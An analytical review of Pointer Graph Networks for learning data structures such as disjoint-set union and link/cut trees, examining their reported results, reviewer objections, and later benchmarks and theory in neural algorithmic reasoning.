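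On the DSU at 100 nodes, nearly half of the pointers are wrong, yet the F1 score is 0.866. One reason may be that pointers can be wrong even when they group the nodes correctly. If 50 nodes form a star and the network picks the wrong node as the centre, all 50 pointers are wrong, but the group is exactly right and the network can still answer every query about it correctly. Conversely, a single wrong pointer at a root can merge two large groups while barely changing the pointer accuracy. The share of node pairs that the pointers correctly place together or apart would be more informative. The node vectors also carry information from earlier operations, so the network may sometimes answer correctly despite wrong pointers.

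Mask accuracy can be misleading because most nodes keep their pointers in any given operation, so a network can score well by never changing anything. If an operation changes four nodes, that strategy scores 80% with 20 nodes and 96% with 100. The PGN's 95.0% at 20 nodes is well above this baseline, but its 97.3% at 100 nodes is only slightly above it. At 100 nodes, the PGN gets an average of 2.7 masks wrong per operation, which is a lot if only about four nodes need changing. Mask accuracy may rise with size because a larger share of the nodes are easy cases.

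A NeurIPS reviewer asked how errors spread over a sequence. The authors replied that F1 measures only the answers, and that a wrong answer at one step doesn't imply a wrong answer at the next. That is true, but a breakdown by step would have shown whether the pointers grow less accurate over 150 operations or settle at a steady error rate.

PGN-Ptrs tests the pointers in another way, by giving them to a new network that only has to answer queries. On the DSU, this network scores higher than the PGN at every size, with 0.889 against 0.866 at 100 nodes, so the pointers contain information that another GNN can use. A reviewer called the result "bothering" because it suggests that training in two stages works better than the joint training the paper proposes.

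The order reverses on the LCT, where PGN-Ptrs scores 0.546 and the PGN scores 0.616. The authors suggested that a PGN can recover from pointer mistakes as it trains, whereas PGN-Ptrs is stuck with frozen pointers. They also suggested that such mistakes matter less on the DSU because many shallow trees can represent the same groups. They did not test this explanation, and the gap is still puzzling because both models use pointers from a fully trained PGN at test time.

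Teacher forcing may account for the DSU half of the reversal, because a PGN never answers queries over its own pointers during training. The second network in PGN-Ptrs trains on the learned pointers from the start, so it can adapt to their flaws. The LCT half may not be a real reversal. The results of PGN-Ptrs at 100 nodes vary by 0.110, more than the 0.070 difference between the models, and at 20 and 50 nodes the difference is only 0.021.

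The authors also examined which nodes influence the answers. Because the network pools its node vectors with a maximum, each position in the pooled vector comes from one node. They counted how often that node lay on the path from either queried node to its root, which is the path a search would follow. Nodes on these paths supplied far more of the pooled vector in the PGN than they would without its pointers and masks. This fits the idea that the PGN attends to the right part of the structure, but the evidence is limited because the queried nodes are themselves on these paths and the input flags them. The count also doesn't measure how much the decoder relies on each position.

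### Does the network find better structures for itself?

The paper's most ambitious claim is that PGNs learn "parallelisable" versions of the data structures they imitate, meaning versions that make better use of a GPU, a chip that processes many items at once. A classical DSU can work with a long chain of pointers until path compression shortens it, but a GNN would do better with a shallow tree from the start.

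There is good evidence that neural networks learn parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2023) compared the two kinds on searching, sorting and a graph problem. Networks learning the parallel algorithms trained faster and, at the standard network size, scored higher on larger inputs in every comparison. But people chose the parallel algorithms in that study, whereas the claim about PGNs is that the network departs from a sequential algorithm in a useful direction by itself.

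The main evidence is one example, in which Veličković and colleagues gave a trained PGN the worst case for a DSU. Each operation joins the next node in order of priority, so the true DSU forms a single chain, as in the first rows of the five-node example. The PGN's pointers represented the correct groups after every operation, in a tree half as deep as the DSU's. In the paper's seven-node chain, information from the far end takes six rounds to reach the root, and halving the depth cuts this to about three.

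The network must have departed from its targets to get there, either by changing pointers that it should have kept or by putting a lower-priority node on top. If it had rewritten only the nodes that the DSU touches, and always put the higher-priority node on top, the chain would have been the only possible result. The authors attribute this to training on the query answers, which they say "nudges" the pointers towards trees that suit a GNN.

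This is hard to accept as it stands, because under teacher forcing the network never gets a better answer during training by building a shallower tree of its own. Keeping the version that answered best on the validation sequences could have favoured helpful departures from the targets more directly, if the network used its own pointers there, as it does in testing. The shallower tree may also have been a lucky error. A chain is already as deep as a tree can be, so a network that made random harmless mistakes would sometimes shorten one.

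A NeurIPS reviewer called the claim interesting and important but asked for "a bit more systematic quantitative analysis". The authors responded with a larger LCT test of 200 nodes and 300 operations, in which the PGN scored 0.636 ± .009 and Oracle-Ptrs scored 0.619 ± .043. They said this supported their view that true LCT pointers form deep graphs, which become harder for a GNN to use as the number of nodes grows.

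The two results overlap, so the test shows that the PGN has caught up with the true pointers, but not that it does better. Oracle-Ptrs has fallen far from its 0.776 at 20 nodes, which supports the view that an LCT's own pointers are a poor graph for message passing. The test doesn't show what shape the PGN's pointers take. They might be shallower, or they might be wrong in ways that matter less when the right ones help so little. Measuring the depth of the learned and true trees across all the test sequences would distinguish these possibilities. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks*, a later survey that Veličković co-wrote, describes the DSU finding more cautiously, as an indication "on small examples".

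## What reviewers and later tests made of it

NeurIPS published four reviews of the paper by Veličković and colleagues, with the comments each reviewer added after reading the authors' reply. All four reviewers accepted that the method was sound but wanted a better explanation of what it was for.

### Why copy an algorithm that already works?

A PGN's pointer and mask targets come from running the data structure it is learning to imitate. One reviewer asked, "if we have the oracle-algorithm, why do we need the neural network?" There is little reason to replace an exact algorithm with a network that makes mistakes, but without such an algorithm, nothing can produce the targets. The reviewer would have been more impressed by a network that learned from the final answers with minimal extra guidance.

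Another reviewer worried that such work would lead to a run of papers "turning any algorithm into neural". The Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 network that learns to read and write its own memory, had already inspired many follow-up papers that the reviewer did not find very insightful.

The authors replied that they wanted to test how well neural networks can reason, not to outperform classical algorithms. They added that a PGN trained on a known algorithm could later transfer to tasks that need similar reasoning. They also pointed to their masks-only model, which beat the other baselines despite being trained without any pointer targets.

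Pre-training resolves the objection in principle, because only the first task needs a known algorithm. But the paper includes no experiment transferring a trained PGN to a new task. The reviewer who asked the question raised the score to 6 but still called the paper borderline. Another kept the original score, partly because the reply included too little about applications.

Veličković returned to the objection three years later in *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient. He concedes that running an algorithm will always work at least as well as running a network trained to copy it, but he describes cases where running the algorithm is not a good option, such as problems whose exact solvers are slow. For setting up computer networks, a trained GNN was more than 490 times faster than the previous best method on some problems, and it satisfied over 90% of the constraints on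 average. This argument doesn't justify using a network to imitate a disjoint-set union (DSU), because the DSU is already faster.

Veličković's other main argument is that a network imitating an algorithm can keep more of the original information, because it works with whole vectors. A route-finding algorithm needs a single number for each road, but real traffic data are noisy and much richer than that. If the number is a poor summary, the algorithm correctly solves the wrong problem. As an example of the network approach, he cites one that learned two network-flow algorithms and then classified blood vessels in a mouse brain, on a graph 180,000 times larger than its training graphs. It beat the best previous GNNs.

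That is the kind of transfer promised in the 2020 reply, on a task with no exact algorithm. However, the pre-training used flow algorithms rather than data structures, so the result supports the general strategy more than it supports learned pointers. The essay lists PGNs among several specialised designs, as the one for "pointer-based data structures". Veličković prefers to develop such components separately. He thinks the Neural Turing Machine fell out of use because it combined too many learned components, which made it hard to tell which had failed.

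### How new were the pointers?

Three of the four reviewers asked for a clearer comparison with two earlier papers. One, by Veličković and others, taught GNNs to execute graph algorithms. The other, *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) by Yan, Swersky and colleagues, taught Transformers subroutines such as sorting. In its design, a mask hides some items from the network's attention, and the network predicts a pointer that is used to update the mask. One reviewer thought this already contained the main idea of the PGN paper, since choosing which items can attend to each other amounts to choosing a graph.

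The authors replied that the two masks serve different purposes. In the earlier design, a masked item drops out of the input. In a PGN, a masked node still sends messages and other nodes can still point to it, but its own pointer does not change. They argued that this loses less information. They also said that their earlier work relied on the links in the input graph, whereas a PGN can reason over links that are not in the input.

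The reviewer had a point about masks and pointers as separate ideas, but PGNs add a graph of pointers, one for each node, that the network carries from one operation to the next. A data structure needs this lasting record, which sorting a list doesn't require.

In a workshop abstract, Veličković and colleagues first wrote that the extra links gave "improved model expressivity". A reviewer pointed out that the theoretical expressivity was the same as that of a fully linked network, which can learn to ignore the links it doesn't need, so they changed the phrase to "improved model generalisation ability" in the final abstract. The new wording fits the DSU results better, because the PGN's advantage there appeared only on inputs larger than those in training.

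### Thirty textbook algorithms

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provided the next large test. Three of its eight authors had worked on PGNs. The benchmark, CLRS-30, covers thirty algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting, searching and shortest paths. Each example includes hints, which are intermediate states of the algorithm that a network can learn to predict. In insertion sort, for example, every item points to the item before it, and the hints record how these pointers change.

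The benchmark took its pointer data type from PGNs. Even networks that send messages between all pairs of nodes predict pointers the way a PGN does, so pointer prediction has been adopted more widely than PGNs' sparse links.

The team started with 94 algorithms and data structures and left out standalone data structures because it did not consider updating an internal state a task in itself. The benchmark therefore has no direct counterpart to the 2020 tests. Its closest task is Kruskal's algorithm, which uses union-find.

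The benchmark's PGN is also less constrained than the original. It passes messages along every link given in the inputs or hints, so a node can have several outgoing links. It also has no mask to keep old pointers unchanged. On algorithms whose hints include pointers, it must still predict some of its own links at test time.

Networks trained on 1,000 examples of 16 nodes for each algorithm, and the main test used 64 nodes. On new 16-node examples, the fully connected network did best on most tasks and scored over 90% on nearly all of them. The table shows how it compared with the PGN at 64 nodes. The last column is Triplet-GMPNN, which Ibarz and colleagues published later in 2022. The scores are F1, as percentages:

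| Test at 64 nodes | Fully connected | PGN | Triplet-GMPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight classes | 44.99 | 50.84 | 74.14 |
| Average of thirty algorithms | 51.02 | 52.31 | 75.98 |
| Maximum subarray | 20.30 | 65.23 | 76.36 |
| Binary search | 36.83 | 76.95 | 77.58 |
| Insertion sort | 19.81 | 44.37 | 78.14 |
| Kruskal | 70.97 | 66.96 | 89.80 |
| Graham scan (convex hull) | 91.04 | 56.87 | 93.62 |
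| Depth-first search | 6.54 | 8.71 | 47.79 |

Veličković and colleagues reported the average over algorithm classes as their main result and said that it agreed with the 2020 findings. But the classes differ in size, and "divide and conquer" contains only one algorithm, maximum subarray, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The PGN's 45-point lead on that algorithm accounts for 5.6 of its 5.85-point lead in the class average. Over the other 29 algorithms, the PGN averaged 51.9% and the fully connected network 52.1%. Each network clearly won on eight algorithms.

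Sparse links help on some algorithms and hurt on others. The PGN led by the most on maximum subarray, binary search and insertion sort, where a step often depends on a few particular positions in a list. It trailed on heapsort and quicksort, two other sorting algorithms, and did badly on Graham scan, which finds the outer boundary of a set of points.

Kruskal's algorithm should have suited the PGN, but the PGN trailed the other network by four points, more than the spread of either network's results over three runs. This is weak evidence against using pointers for union-find, because Kruskal's algorithm also has to take the edges in order of weight, and a network can fail at that while handling the connectivity checks well. The benchmark's PGN also lacked the mask, and in 2020 removing the mask made the PGN perform worse than the fully connected network on larger inputs.

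### The fully connected network takes the lead

Triplet-GMPNN, which later scored 74.14%, sends messages between all pairs of nodes. Ibarz and colleagues chose this design so that the network could handle input graphs that don't suit the task. They also let it combine information about three nodes at a time, which helps with algorithms that store values on edges. With 64 nodes, it processes 262,144 triplets per step, whereas the original PGN would send at most 128 messages and score 4,096 pairs of nodes to choose its pointers.

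The same training and design improvements raised the PGN's class average from 50.84% to 69.31%, so most of the progress in 2022 had little to do with which nodes were linked. The remaining gap of about five points suggests that sparse links were now hurting performance on this benchmark, although the paper doesn't break down the improved PGN's results by algorithm.

One of the improvements resembles the PGN's mask. Ibarz and colleagues noted that many algorithms change only a few nodes at each step, while an ordinary GNN updates them all. They added a gate that controls how much of each node's vector changes. It initially lets through only about 5% of an update, so the network has to learn when to make larger changes. Unlike the mask, the gate acts on vectors instead of pointers and can be partly open, but the reasoning is the same. The gate raised the average score considerably when the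 network learned one algorithm at a time, but made results worse when one network learned all thirty. The strongest network of 2022 therefore had something like the PGN's mask but not its sparse links, which fits the 2020 result that masks mattered more than pointer targets.

### Graphs a hundred times larger

Linking every node to every other takes a lot of computation on large graphs, but 64 nodes is too few for this to matter much. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 1,600. To keep the computation manageable, it sent messages only along the edges of the input graph.

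Their benchmark includes a model called PGN, but it does not choose its own links. It borrows the formula that a PGN uses to compute messages and applies it to the input graph. The networks in the main comparison also trained without hints, so the model had no intermediate pointer targets. GIN and RecGNN are two other GNNs. These are the results on random graphs of 1,600 nodes:

| Algorithm | Measure | PGN | GIN | RecGNN | Whole graphs correct, PGN |
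|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | node accuracy | 98.9% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | node accuracy | 92.2% | 72.8% | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| Maximal independent set | node F1 | 97.3% | 41.1% | 70.6% | 2.0% |
| Prim (spanning tree) | node accuracy | 71.9% | 72.9% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| Depth-first search | node accuracy | 25.8% | 16.5% | 16.8% | 0.0% |

On a sixth task, finding the distance from a given node to the node farthest from it, the PGN was right on 64.6% of graphs and RecGNN on 63.0%.

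The PGN's message formula works well, especially for Dijkstra's algorithm and maximal independent set (choosing nodes so that no two are neighbours and no more can be added). But the model tested has no learned pointers, so these results are not evidence for them. Accuracy per node can also be misleading. On breadth-first search, the model's 98.9% accuracy leaves about 18 wrong nodes in a graph of 1,600, and it got no whole graph right. The 2020 scores for individual answers have the same weakness.

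Minder and colleagues left Kruskal's algorithm out of SALSA-CLRS because its union-find pointers can lead to any node in the graph. Predicting them means considering every pair of nodes, which would undo the efficiency gained from sparse messages. The original PGN has the same problem, and SALSA-CLRS did not test the nearest-neighbour lookup that the PGN paper proposed for it.

### Other data structures

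Several later projects gave GNNs other kinds of memory. In *Persistent Message Passing* (2021), Strathmann, Veličković and colleagues kept the idea of predicting which nodes an operation affects, and saved old vectors so that later queries could use them. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023), by Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, added a stack to a GNN so that it could save part of its state and return to it later. This improved its results on larger graphs for depth-first search, a task on which the PGN had scored only 8.71% in CLRS-30. *Neural Priority Queues for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), by Jain, Veličković and Liò, added a learned priority queue, which serves the most urgent item first.

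These designs build the data structure into the network, which learns to use it. A designer still has to know which structure the task needs, so the designs only partly answer the reviewers' main objection.

*Discovering Data Structures* (2024), by Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues, trains two networks to develop a data structure without an existing one to copy. One network arranges a set of data, and the other answers queries about it with a limited number of lookups. They are trained together on the answers to those queries. To find the nearest number in a list, they learned to sort the list and run something like binary search. For points in more dimensions, some of the learned arrangements resembled k-d trees, a classical structure that repeatedly divides space in two.

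This is close to what the reviewer had asked for in 2020. It shows that a network can find a useful structure without imitating one, but not that the same approach would work for dynamic connectivity. In nearest-neighbour search, the network can arrange the data once and then answer many queries. A link/cut tree (LCT) has to be reorganised after every operation, and a mistake can affect everything that follows. The 2020 model that learned its pointers from answers alone did improve results on the LCT task, but those results varied widely from run to run.

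### From high scores to exact execution

Some researchers later tried to eliminate errors altogether instead of raising average scores. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, makes a network represent each step of an algorithm as a combination of a few fixed states. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi explain that the network trains on the correct states, with no gradient passing from one step to the next. The method achieved perfect test scores on several algorithms, and its design lets researchers prove that a learned algorithm is correct on all inputs.

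A PGN's pointers and masks are discrete, and it trains on the correct ones, but it also keeps a vector of continuous numbers for each node, where small errors can build up. A fully discrete version could in principle do without these vectors for a DSU, but for an LCT it would need extra targets for the parts of the state that the pointers don't capture. Discrete states also make the reviewers' objection harder to answer, since the designer has to know the algorithm in even more detail.

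Two theoretical papers from 2026 study when GNNs can learn algorithms reliably. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* trains small networks on the individual instructions a node follows, then uses them together as a GNN. Its guarantee covers breadth-first search, depth-first search and any other algorithm in which nodes work only with messages from their neighbours, if memory and the number of neighbours are limited.

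That last condition is awkward for a DSU, where path compression tends to make many nodes point to one root. The method sets aside $D^2+1$ message slots when a node can have up to $D$ neighbours, so a star of 100 nodes, with $D = 99$, needs 9,802 slots. The links also stay fixed while the algorithm runs, so the guarantee does not cover a network that chooses new pointers after each operation.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives conditions under which a GNN trained on small examples can approximate an algorithm on inputs of any size, with a bound on the worst case. Much like the PGN authors' 2020 reply, it argues that known algorithms offer a controlled way to study learning, and that the aim is not to replace solvers that already work.

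The theory also bears on how to pool messages. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi note that adding up messages without rescaling them can break the conditions for this kind of guarantee. In October 2026 they tested the effect on the SALSA-CLRS version of GIN, using only runs that had learned breadth-first search well on small graphs. Three of the 7 runs with the usual maximum later marked nodes as reached before the search had got there, compared with all 7 runs with a sum. This supports the PGN's use of the maximum, at least for breadth-first search.

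They also ran the SALSA-CLRS version of PGN. All ten runs learned the small graphs, 99% of which were at most five steps deep. On chains of 64 tightly linked groups of nodes, where the search takes about 77 steps on average, one run marked nodes as reached too early. It made the same mistake on mazes, starting at nearly the same step, so the number of neighbours was probably not the cause. Even in the runs that avoided this error, the separate output that gives each node's parent failed on the deepest chains.

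Learned pointers should help most on long chains, because a good pointer can replace many steps with one. This model could not take such shortcuts, since it had to follow the edges of the input graph.
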